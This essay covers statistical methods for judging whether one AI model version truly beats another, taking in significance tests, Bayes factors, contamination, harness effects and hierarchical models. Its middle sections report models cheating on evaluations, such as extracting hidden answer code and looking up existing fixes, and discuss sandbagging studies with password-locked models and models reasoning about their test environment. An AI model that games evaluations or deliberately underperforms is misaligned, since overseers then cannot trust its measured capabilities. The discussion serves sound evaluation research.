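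Giving "nothing changed" its own lump of prior probability is reasonable for some comparisons. It makes sense when a developer is checking whether a provider still serves the same weights, because "nothing changed" is a real possibility. It probably doesn't for a fine-tuned model, where it is better to ask how much the model changed and in which direction.

In 2018 about 80 researchers proposed lowering the conventional threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, because a p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a Bayes factor between roughly 14 and 26. Mayo and Hand do not object to stricter thresholds, but they object to using Bayes factors to judge p-values and deny that the two measures should agree. They quote the statistician Stephen Senn, who compared the idea to replacing a minimum height of six feet for police recruits with a minimum weight of six stone.

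### Alternatives chosen before the data

Berkson's criticism fits Fisher's tests better than Neyman and Pearson's, which require an alternative hypothesis from the start. An evaluator who specifies "the new version wins more than half the flips" as the alternative has already said what to believe if the test rejects "no change".

That answer is fairly vague, though, and a more specific alternative can make the test reject the hypothesis that fits the data better. Suppose the evaluator tests "no change" against the developer's prediction that 90% of flips will be gains. With 80 flips, the best test that keeps false alarms below 5% rejects "no change" at 48 gains or more. The observed 50 gains are enough to reject "no change" in favor of 90%, although the data are 160 million times more probable under "no change".

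Neyman and Pearson would have blamed the evaluator's choice of error rates. A test with that cutoff almost never misses a true rate of 90%, so the evaluator can be much stricter about false alarms. If they require 59 gains instead, both kinds of error become rarer than 1 in 50,000, and they would keep "no change" after seeing 50 gains. The theory gives a sensible result when the evaluator balances the two risks, as its founders advised, but not when they use the routine 5% threshold. Readers can't see this problem in a report that gives only the threshold and the verdict. A version of Berkson's point remains true, because an evaluator can name an alternative in advance, reject the null hypothesis, and still have strong evidence against that alternative.

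### Testing before anyone has an explanation

Fisher argued that a scientist can test a null hypothesis before having any alternative. In *Fisher's Alternative to the Alternative*, Senn finds the argument in a letter Fisher wrote to the biologist Chester Bliss in October 1938. Neyman and Pearson choose the test with the most power, but power depends on the alternative, and scientists often don't know enough to specify one. A scientist who knew enough would already know more than the experiment was supposed to find out. Fisher thought scientists should instead use tests that experience had shown to be sensitive.

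Suppose a developer scores a model every week for 20 weeks, and the provider says the model has stayed the same. Mayo and Hand describe a test that replaces each week-to-week change with a plus or a minus and counts the unbroken runs of one sign. If the scores are independent draws from one distribution, the expected number of runs among n scores is (2n − 1)/3, with a standard error of √((16n − 29)/90). For 20 weeks, that is 13 runs with a standard error of 1.8. If the developer sees only eight, the result is 2.8 standard errors below the expected number. Something is making the scores move in long stretches, and the test lets the developer detect this without a theory of the cause.

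Comparing hypotheses can't replace this kind of check. The results of the 80 flips are about 33 trillion times more likely if the new version's true win rate is 20% than if it is 10%, but both hypotheses are absurd, since it won 62.5%. Mayo and Hand make the general complaint that the better of two hypotheses by likelihood ratio may still be a bad one. They add that Bayesians use simple significance tests to check whether their models fit. Jaynes did too, when he used the goodness-of-fit statistic to judge his two defects.

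Senn has some sympathy with Fisher's argument but doesn't think it is entirely fair, because no statistician has enough experience to rely on it for choosing every test. For example, Senn prefers odds ratios to differences in risk when he combines medical trials. He first reached that view by theoretical argument, and studies of large collections of trials supported it only later. He also mentions that Jimmie Savage, a leading Bayesian, suspected that Fisher's idea of a "sensitive" test was much the same as power.

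According to a comment under Senn's post, Neyman replied that a test always depends on some idea of the alternatives, even if nobody states it. Someone with complete freedom to choose the statistic can find a test that gives the opposite conclusion on the same data. The developer who counts runs has already guessed that any trouble will show up as drift.

Schiffels works through an example from Jaynes that shows how much the choice of test statistic matters. In 29 tosses, a thick coin lands heads 14 times, tails 14 times and on its edge once. Ms. A, who has seen the coin, expects it to land on its edge 0.2% of the time, with heads and tails equally likely otherwise. Mr. B has never seen a coin and expects each of the three results a third of the time. The data are about 480 times more probable under Ms. A's hypothesis. But the goodness-of-fit statistic is 15.3 for hers and 11.7 for his, so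 his appears to fit better. The statistic divides by the expected count, which is only 0.058 for Ms. A's edge landings, so the single edge landing dominates her total.

Schiffels reports p-values of 0.0005 for Ms. A and 0.003 for Mr. B. The first is badly wrong, because the usual approximation fails when expected counts are so small. Under Ms. A's hypothesis, the exact probability of a statistic at least that large is 0.056, nearly all of which is the chance of at least one edge landing. An exact test at the 5% level would therefore keep her hypothesis and reject his. This makes the example less damaging to significance tests than Jaynes suggests, but the statistic still ranks Mr. B's hypothesis above Ms. A's, as one would expect from Neyman's argument.

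Jaynes objects that rejecting a hypothesis with a significance test doesn't tell us what to believe in its place. This is true of Fisher's tests, but Fisher would not have thought it a serious objection, because he wanted to know whether there was anything to explain. Someone had to notice that Wolf's die was biased before it made sense to ask whether its spots or corners caused the bias.

The dispute over prior information is harder to settle. According to the encyclopedia entry *Statistics, Foundations of*, Fisher accepted Bayes's method only when observed frequencies supplied the prior. Jaynes had no frequencies for defects in ivory dice, but he knew roughly how people make such dice. A strict Fisherian would have to leave that knowledge out of the calculation, but would probably still use it to decide what to investigate next.

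### What the test could have detected

Mayo's own defense of testing rests on what she calls severity. Data are evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a test that would probably have found it false, if it were false. For the claim that the new version wins more than a certain share of flips, the severity is the probability of a less impressive result than the observed one if the true share were only that large. The normal approximation gives these values for 50 gains in 80 flips:

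| Claim about the new version | Severity |
|---|---|
| Wins more than 50% of flips | 0.99 |
| Wins more than 55% | 0.91 |
| Wins more than 60% | 0.68 |
| Wins more than 65% | 0.32 |
| Wins more than 90% | almost 0 |

The evaluator has good grounds for saying that the new version is better, fair grounds for a gain above 1.6 points (the 55% row), and poor grounds for a gain above 3.2. The claim of a 90% win rate, which caused trouble for the Neyman–Pearson test, gets no support. This answers the charge that significance tests give no guidance on what to believe in place of the null hypothesis, at least about the size of a change. A likelihood ratio of 11 for a 60% win rate is compatible with a severity of 0.68 because the ratio compares exactly 60% with exactly 50%, while the severity concerns every rate above 60%.

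Severity doesn't extend so easily to causes. A comment, apparently by Mayo, on Gelman's (2013) blog post *popper and jaynes* argues against careless users of significance tests that a model's misfit alone doesn't justify choosing a particular alternative, because many could repair it. Jaynes would have agreed, but he wanted the known mechanisms in the calculation from the beginning, whereas Mayo wants further tests, each designed to expose a particular flaw.

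In this example, the severities nearly equal the posterior probabilities from a prior that treats all win rates as equally likely. A Bayesian who knows that only one compressed copy in ten improves would use a different prior and be less confident. The severity would still be 0.99, because it measures how thoroughly the data have tested the claim, not how plausible the claim was beforehand. Jaynes's objection about prior information therefore stands, unless one agrees with Mayo that a claim's plausibility should be kept separate from how well it has been tested.

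### Searching for a result

The defenders' best reply concerns data-dredging, the practice of searching through many possible findings and reporting the impressive ones. A Bonferroni correction protects significance tests against this. Mayo (2025), in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, argues that Bayes factors offer no such protection. A Bayes factor depends only on the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis, and searching doesn't change those probabilities.

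Suppose a developer compares two versions on 20 skills, with 20 flips on each. On the skill with the best result, the new version wins 15 of the 20. The likelihood ratio for a 75% win rate over a 50% one on that skill is 13.7, however many other skills the developer looked at. But if the versions are identical, there is still about a 34% chance that at least one of the 20 skills shows a result this good. A significance test adjusted for the 20 comparisons would not count the result as significant, since its one-sided p-value of 0.02 is far above the adjusted threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

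A careful Bayesian can reply that the proper hypothesis is that one of the 20 skills improved, without specifying which, and that the evidence for it is the average of the 20 likelihood ratios. If the other 19 skills each split 10–10, their ratios are 0.056 each and the average is 0.74, so the data count slightly against that hypothesis. No separate adjustment is necessary because the average already includes the 19 even splits. In a footnote, Mayo and Hand allow that a Bayesian who sets out all the hypotheses in advance may claim to avoid the problem. Their objection still holds when people report Bayes factors one comparison at a time, as they often do.

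Neither method helps if the developer keeps the 19 skills secret. Mayo and Hand describe the case of Scott Harkonen, head of the drug company InterMune, who announced that a drug improved survival in a fatal lung disease. The trial had missed its primary outcome. He had found the benefit in a subgroup by searching the unblinded data, and he didn't disclose the search. A court found him guilty of wire fraud. In his last appeals, he and his defenders cited the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values to support his reading of the data.

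At Mayo's talk, the philosopher Ben Jantzen suggested that AI leaderboards have the same weakness, because entrants can keep adjusting their models to a public test set. Mayo pointed out that competitions usually base the final ranking on hidden data and limit the number of submissions. She isn't yet convinced that climbing a leaderboard is like dredging for p-values. The computer scientist Ben Recht was even less worried. His formal analysis implies that entrants should be able to climb the public leaderboard with models that do badly on hidden data, but he says he doesn't see this in practice and has no idea why.

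## If the score has changed, has the capability changed?

Suppose the test on the 500 questions was right and the new version's true score is higher. The developer would like to conclude that the new version is better at the skill the questions test, which is a stronger claim. A score also depends on the software around the model, the rule for grading its answers, and whether it has seen the questions before. A change in any of these can raise the score without any change in capability.

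observed change in score = change in capability + systematic error + sampling error

Sampling error comes from chance in which questions are chosen and how the model answers them, and it is the only error that the p-values and intervals so far have covered. Systematic error, or bias, is anything else that moves the two scores apart, and asking more questions doesn't reduce it. Suppose the capability hasn't changed, but a flaw in the comparison favors the new version by three points. With 500 questions, the standard error is 1.78 points, and the test will miss the gap more often than not. With 50,000 questions, the standard error is 0.18 points, which puts the gap about 17 standard errors from zero, and the developer will be nearly certain, wrongly, that the capability has improved.

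Each rival explanation predicts something that the others don't. In the table, a harness is the software that gives a model tools, manages its memory and carries out its actions. Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get the best performance from a model.

| Explanation for the gain | What it predicts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | The gain shrinks on new or altered questions | Give both versions fresh questions |
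| A different harness or token budget | The old version also gains under the new conditions | Run both versions under both sets of conditions |
| Better elicitation | The old version catches up if evaluators work as hard on it | Prompt, equip and tune both versions equally |
| Cheating | Passes depend on shortcuts that the task forbids | Read the transcripts, close the shortcuts and rerun |
| Faulty scoring | The gain changes when someone regrades the same answers | Regrade a sample against known correct answers |
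| Awareness of the test, or deliberate underperformance by the old version | The old version's score depends on cues that it is a test, or jumps after very little training | Vary the cues; fine-tune on a few correct answers |

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on much of the web, including pages that contain benchmark questions and answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such leaks in four base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of the HumanEval programming problems along with their reference solutions, in one case down to a typo. None of this text was in the input,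 so ERNIE had almost certainly seen it in training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the problems and solutions.

It is less clear how much the leaks raised the scores. The researchers recalculated each score with every leaked question marked wrong, which lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last of the four. This underestimates its capability, because the model could have solved some of those questions anyway. It is fairer to compare its accuracy on the questions it reproduced with its accuracy on the rest. On OpenBookQA, a set of 500 science questions, ERNIE reproduced 427 and got 99% of those right, but it also got 71 of the other 73 (97%) right. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it got 92% of the reproduced questions right and 87% of the rest. Either the leaks added only a few points, or the model had also memorized questions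 that it didn't write out. Testing it on new questions would show which is true.

The researchers also reran a benchmark of slightly altered versions of 89 familiar coding tasks. Scores fell by 13.3 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 15.8 points for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The altered tasks might be harder, so an evaluator comparing two versions of a model should check whether the new version's lead shrinks rather than whether its score falls.

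This check needs a lot of data. For an evaluator to have 80% power to detect that a four-point lead disappears on fresh questions, the difference between the leads on the original and fresh questions must have a standard error of at most 1.43 points. The original 500 questions alone contribute a standard error of 1.78 points, so no number of separately written questions would be enough. Altering each original question works better, because the evaluator can compare it with its own variant.

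Transcripts sometimes contain more direct evidence. On 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor did so on one. When asked to list their instructions in a separate probe, K3.1 Pro stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and its predecessor on 6. For a task that required a harmonization in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked. But vocal ranges are also textbook material, and an automatic judge did the counting, so some of these matches may not reflect knowledge of the hidden tests.

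Most contamination leaves fainter traces. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports experiments in which methods for detecting whether a model had trained on a particular text did barely better than chance. In other experiments, a classifier that did not use the model at all seemed to do well, but only because the "seen" and "unseen" texts came from different periods. Contamination is easier to detect by combining weak signals over a whole test set than by judging single questions. It is harder to detect in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) suggests that these models learn the method behind a leaked solution and apply it to similar questions, so they behave the same way on seen and unseen questions. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a review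 of 55 studies found no consistently reliable detection method. A detector's failure to find contamination is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The foundation behind it ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses in September 2026 and published both sets of scores on the day the model launched. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

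| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores with the two harnesses are 62.7% and 99.9%. More games would make both figures more precise but wouldn't close the gap, because the figures measure the model under different conditions. A larger token budget doesn't explain the gap either, since the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses.

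Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The reported gain of 92 points therefore comes partly from a change of harness, and the gain on the Standard harness is 55 points.

A full check would run both models on both harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) provides some of the missing data. On the benchmark's public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI preserved its reasoning and condensed its conversations. Astra's score of 99.9% is still about 60 points higher. The comparison is rough, because Astra's score comes from a different set of games, on which Sol had scored lower. But Astra seems to be a huge improvement over Sol on either harness.

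Sol's threefold rise also came from better elicitation, since the model stayed the same. If OpenAI had discovered those settings a few months later and used them only for Astra, the new model would have got credit for something the old one could already do. Which score to use depends on the claim. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing developers, but a safety team should care more about the higher score, because anyone building on OpenAI's API can use the same features.

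*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, in one harness and 55.4% in another, a larger gap than the gains of two to four points that papers often present as advances. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, cites more than 200,000 runs as evidence that the computing resources allotted to each run can change the pass rate even when the model and harness are fixed.

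*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) gives a more reassuring result. Across its benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. But successive versions of one model differ much less than the best and worst models. The analysis also estimates only each harness's average effect, so it doesn't account for a harness suiting some models better than others.

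Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured that possibility. They define reliability as the share of the variation in models' average scores that would persist with other tasks and harnesses:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

M is the variance between models, T and H measure how much the models' relative standing varies from task to task and from harness to harness, and E is the remaining noise. With t tasks and h harnesses, increasing t brings T/t and E/(t × h) toward zero but leaves H/h unchanged. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks and two harnesses, the estimated reliability was 0.148, and infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Unlimited tasks would add no more than about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. These figures are very uncertain because two or three harnesses per benchmark are too few to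 estimate H well, but adding tasks does not reduce H/h whatever the value of H.

### Three answers to one question

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, had trouble with cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness, and the estimate depended on how to count those attempts:

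| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success rewards the model for finding the answer key. Excluding attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. More long tasks would narrow the interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but they wouldn't settle which rule to use. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on Sol's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

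The most direct check is to remove the shortcut and run the task again. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit by Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool. An auditing agent read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro and judged that in 63% of them the model had looked up the existing fix rather than working it out. When Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, the scores dropped sharply. The rerun is stronger evidence than the 63% figure, because an auditing agent can misread a transcript, and a model that looked up an answer might have solved the task without it.

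### When the grader is wrong

A faulty scorer can hide a real change or create a false one. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scorer checked the format of the submission and the agent's own report of its work, but never compared the records with the correct ones. Invented records got 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct records, and an empty file with a tidy report got 0.648. The harness also did most of the difficult work, such as retrying failed requests. Two leading models each averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no AI model got 96.8.

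Fixing the scorer alone left all the models tied, because the harness was still doing the work. When Zhang and colleagues also had the models do that work, scores ranged from zero to 0.974. They also tested an intermediate version in which the models decided only whether to retry or skip a failed request. No model skipped in 120 attempts, so more attempts of the same kind would not have shown whether the choice mattered.

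Even an accurate scorer may measure something narrower than people assume. METR (2026) had software maintainers review solutions that passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would not have accepted many of them, so a rise in the pass rate needn't mean an equal rise in usable work. METR doesn't take the maintainers' verdicts as proof of a basic limit on what the models can do, since feedback or better elicitation might fix the problems.

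### Models that hold back

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than in ordinary use, and it could deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. If the old version was sandbagging and the new one isn't, the score will rise without any change in capability. A lower score on a dangerous skill is more worrying, because the new version may have lost the skill or may be hiding it. METR noticed that Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment.

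*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch this. One team fine-tuned five models, training two of them to underperform on certain tasks unless the input contained a password. To show that the ability was still there, each of the two had to score at least ten points higher with the password, and the difference had to be significant on McNemar's test with 100 samples. A second team tried to find the sandbagging models without the password.

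The second team first read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models as sandbaggers. The probes detected one sandbagger, but they also reacted to harmless habits that the first team had planted, such as overusing double negatives. Once the second team could train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

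Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. Suppose it improves every sandbagger and a third of honest models. An improvement is then only three times as likely from a sandbagger as from an honest model (a likelihood ratio of 3), while no improvement would rule sandbagging out. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons, so real cases may be less clear. Training on tasks other than the sandbagged ones did not work.

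### Adding systematic error to an interval

An evaluator can show some of this uncertainty by reporting the result under every defensible analysis, as METR did for Sol. METR (2026) had done the same for its statistical model in March, after finding a mistake in it. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths. The fit had included a penalty on steep curves, and removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR's confidence intervals had not covered this error because they come from resampling the tasks and attempts, and every resample went through the same faulty fit.

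METR then tried other reasonable analyses. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, its top-scoring model at the time:

| Analysis | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12.0 hours |
| Capping the length of every task at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| Using only tasks that are not public | 7.2 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7.6 hours |
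| Both of the last two changes | 5.3 hours |

METR says other reasonable choices generally give estimates within its published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two each way. But nearly all of these alternatives lower the estimate, so the uncertainty is lopsided. Better results can also lower the estimate. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because perfect results on short tasks make the curve steeper and it reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

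A list of results is honest but can be hard to use. For Sol, it runs from 5 hours to more than 11,000 if one includes the intervals. The alternative is to give the size of the bias its own prior. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation τ, and the sampling error is approximately normal, the evaluator subtracts m from the observed change and uses

total standard error = √(sampling standard error² + τ²)

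Suppose the developer scored the new version on the 500 questions with an updated harness, and thinks such updates typically move scores by about two points in either direction. Then m is 0 and τ is 2. The table shows what would happen if the observed gain stayed at four points as the benchmark grew:

| Questions | 95% interval, sampling error only | 95% interval, including bias |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 to 7.5 | −1.2 to 9.2 |
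| 5,000 | 2.9 to 5.1 | −0.1 to 8.1 |
| 50,000 | 3.7 to 4.3 | 0.1 to 7.9 |

The right-hand interval never gets much narrower than eight points, because the scores measure only the sum of the capability change and the bias. Some biases have an expected direction. If the developer suspects, for example, that leaked questions added two points, give or take one, the best estimate with 500 questions falls to two points and the interval runs from −2.0 to 6.0.

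The developer has to choose τ by judgment unless there are data on it, such as the variation between harnesses that Hardy and colleagues estimated. Checking what caused the bias can reduce τ. If the developer reruns the old version in the updated harness, still finds a four-point gain, and judges the remaining bias to be about half a point, the interval for the original 500 questions becomes 0.4 to 7.6 points, which is narrower than the interval from 50,000 questions with mismatched harnesses.

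## How do Bayesian methods measure a change, and do they perform better?

Giving the bias a prior was a Bayesian step in an otherwise ordinary calculation. An evaluator can also start with a probability distribution for the size of the change between two versions and update it with the data.

### A posterior for the 80 flips

Let θ be the share of flips that the new version would win in the long run. An evaluator with no view about θ can use a uniform prior, which treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of 50 wins and 30 losses is proportional to θ⁵⁰(1 − θ)³⁰. Multiplying by a uniform prior doesn't change the shape of this curve, so the posterior is the distribution with that shape, Beta(51, 31). The uniform prior is itself Beta(1, 1), so the evaluator gets the posterior by adding the 50 wins to the first number and the 30 losses to the second.

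The posterior mean is 51/82, or 62.2%, and the 95% credible interval runs from 52% to 72%. There is a 98.7% probability that θ is above one half, which would mean the new version is better. Williams calls this analysis a Bayesian McNemar's test because it depends only on the flips.

To estimate the gain in points, the evaluator also has to account for uncertainty about how often questions flip. Applying the same rule to all four cells of the 500-question table, by adding one to each count, gives a joint posterior (a Dirichlet distribution, the many-category version of the Beta). The estimated gain is 4.0 points, with a 95% credible interval from 0.5 to 7.5.

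The paired confidence interval was also 0.5 to 7.5, so with a uniform prior and 500 questions, the Bayesian analysis doesn't measure the change any more precisely. But the evaluator can say that the gain has a 95% probability of lying in this range, and can calculate the probability that it lies in any other range.

### Changes too small to matter

Williams recommends choosing a zone of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter for the purpose at hand. The evaluator then calculates the probability that the new version is worse than the zone, inside it, or better than it. If one of the three reaches 95%, that is the verdict. Otherwise the comparison is undecided. These are the results for the 500 questions:

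| Zone of practical equivalence | Worse | Equivalent | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No zone | 1.3% | – | 98.7% |
| Within 0.5 points | 0.6% | 2.0% | 97.4% |
| Within 1 point | 0.3% | 4.5% | 95.2% |
| Within 2 points | under 0.1% | 13.5% | 86.5% |

The new version just qualifies as better with a one-point zone, but the result is undecided with a two-point zone. Because the width of the zone can change the conclusion, the evaluator has to choose it before seeing the data, like the margin in an equivalence test.

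For differences with no natural scale, Williams suggests a zone that extends a tenth of a standard deviation either side of no difference. For flips, this means a win rate between roughly 45% and 55%. With this zone, the new version has a 91% probability of being better, so the result is undecided. But the zone's size in points varies by benchmark, from about 0.4 points either way when 4% of questions flip to 1.6 points when 16% flip and 4 points when 40% flip. A zone set in points is better if the evaluator can justify one.

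Requiring a 95% probability that the true gain or loss exceeds one point is stricter than McNemar's test. On 500 questions, the observed gain must reach about 3.9 points instead of 3.5. If nothing has changed, the rule gives a false alarm about 3% of the time instead of 5%, but it detects a true four-point gain only about half the time, compared with 61% for McNemar's test. Declaring two versions equivalent is harder still. Even if gains and losses exactly balance, 500 questions with 16% of answers flipping give only a 42% probability that the true difference is within one point. Reaching 95% would take about 6,100 questions.

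The three probabilities are still more informative than a non-significant result. In one of Williams's examples, two classifiers use video to estimate whether a mouse is visible in its cage. A t-test of the difference between them gives a p-value of 0.38. The Bayesian analysis gives a 66% probability that they are practically equivalent, a 33% probability that the first is better and a 1% probability that the second is.

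Williams argues for Bayesian estimation because it estimates how large the difference probably is, which is what people usually want to know. Like Berkson, he objects that a large enough test set can make a trivial difference significant. This is a good reason not to report a p-value alone, but a confidence interval or an equivalence test also addresses the problem. Williams complains that the 0.05 threshold is only a convention, but his 95% rule and default zone are conventions too.

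Another comparison from the mouse study shows that a posterior can be as misleading as a p-value. The first classifier beat a third one with a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ and a posterior probability that rounds to 100%. But the score rewarded accurate probabilities, and the third classifier's raw outputs were not well calibrated. After a standard correction to all the classifiers' outputs, the comparison was inconclusive.

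### Estimating a change or testing for one

Estimation gave a 98.7% probability of an improvement, while the earlier Bayes factor calculation left a 37% probability that nothing had changed. The results differ because the Bayes factor calculation put extra prior probability on a win rate of exactly 50%. Estimation assumes that the versions differ at least slightly and measures by how much.

Estimates of the change also depend less on the prior than Bayes factors do. Replacing the uniform prior with Beta(10, 10), which favors win rates near one half, lowers the estimated win rate only from 62% to 60% and the probability that the new version is better from 98.7% to 97.8%. But the Bayes factor doubles, from 1.7 to 3.4, because the new prior puts less weight on extreme win rates that fit the data badly. An evaluator who is unsure about the prior is therefore safer estimating the change, unless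 exactly zero change is a serious possibility. A zone of practical equivalence is a useful compromise because the evaluator can conclude that nothing important changed without assigning a special prior probability to zero change.

### Borrowing from other tasks

A benchmark often covers many subjects with few questions on each. The evaluator could analyze every subject separately, which gives noisy estimates, or combine them all, which assumes that every subject changed by the same amount. A hierarchical model is between the two. It treats the true changes in the subjects as draws from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution from the data. If the average change and the spread are known, the estimate for one subject is

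w × (its own observed change) + (1 − w) × (average change), where w = τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

τ is the standard deviation of the true changes across subjects. When a subject has little data, its standard error is large and w is small, so the model pulls the estimate strongly toward the average, an effect called shrinkage.

Suppose the average gain is four points, τ is three points, and 16% of questions flip. Then the model gives these estimates:

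| Observed change in one subject (points) | Estimate with 50 questions | Estimate with 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| +12 | +5.8 | +9.9 |
| +4 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| −16 | −0.4 | −10.8 |

With 50 questions, a subject's own result has a standard error of 5.7 points. If the subjects vary as the model assumes, shrinkage cuts the typical error by more than half. Shrinkage is also why many Bayesians don't correct for multiple comparisons, because it moves the most extreme of many noisy results furthest toward the average.

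The loss of 16 points on 50 questions in the last row of the table could mean that eight answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, which has a p-value of 0.008. The model shrinks this decline almost to zero because such a large one is implausible if τ is three points. If fine-tuning had damaged only that skill, the assumption of a common distribution would be wrong, and the model would greatly underestimate the damage.

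In a real example from Williams, researchers compared how well a graph neural network and a language model recognized naturally occurring sentences that mix two languages, using 11 language pairs. For Turkish and English, the language model won 64 of the 94 flips, and the analysis of that pair alone gave a 99.6% probability that it was practically better. The other ten pairs were all undecided. For one of them, Danish and English, McNemar's test gave a p-value just under 0.05, but the Bayesian analysis gave only a 57% probability of a difference outside the zone.

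Williams then fitted a hierarchical model to all 11 pairs and used it to predict the result for a new pair. It gave a 74% probability that the two systems would be practically equivalent, 21% that the language model would be better and 5% that the graph network would be. He doesn't report how the hierarchical model changes the Turkish–English estimate, but his fitted values imply that it adds the equivalent of roughly 200 flips, split almost evenly. This lowers the language model's share from 68% to about 57%. The amount of pooling is very uncertain, and plausible values for it put the share between 53% and 65%.

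Which estimate to use depends on whether Turkish–English is an ordinary pair that had a lucky result or differs from the others in some relevant way. The flips alone aren't enough to tell. Reporting both the separate and pooled estimates at least lets readers see that the choice matters, as it did for the Active Site trial. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a check on evaluations that stop early, in which a hierarchical model resolves comparisons that are undecided on their own. Those results depend on data from the other comparisons, so they are only as reliable as the assumption that all the comparisons are alike.

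### HiBayES on two models and four benchmarks

UK AISI has built a software package for hierarchical analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes it as reliable even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, which would be valuable for tests that cost hundreds of dollars per task.

In one of their worked analyses, they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding benchmarks and two reading and reasoning benchmarks. The hierarchical model nested benchmarks within domains and domains within AI models. On DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science coding problems, the 95% credible intervals were 34% to 40% for Claude and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no reading questions, they were 75% to 78% for Claude and 80% to 83% for GPT-4o. Ordinary t-tests also showed that GPT-4o was better on both.

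The agreement is unsurprising with thousands of questions. Luettgau and colleagues argue that conventional error bars are overconfident because they came out narrower than the Bayesian model's intervals. But the error bars in their comparison show one standard error either way, which covers only about 68%, while the credible intervals cover 95%. In another example, Claude's score on 1,257 coding questions has a credible interval of 44% to 49%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval from the same figures is 44% to 50%, so the example doesn't show that the conventional method underestimates the uncertainty.

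The hierarchical model in the two-model comparison also uses only the total number of correct answers on each benchmark, so it can't account for which questions both models got right. An evaluator comparing two versions would want to add a term for each question.

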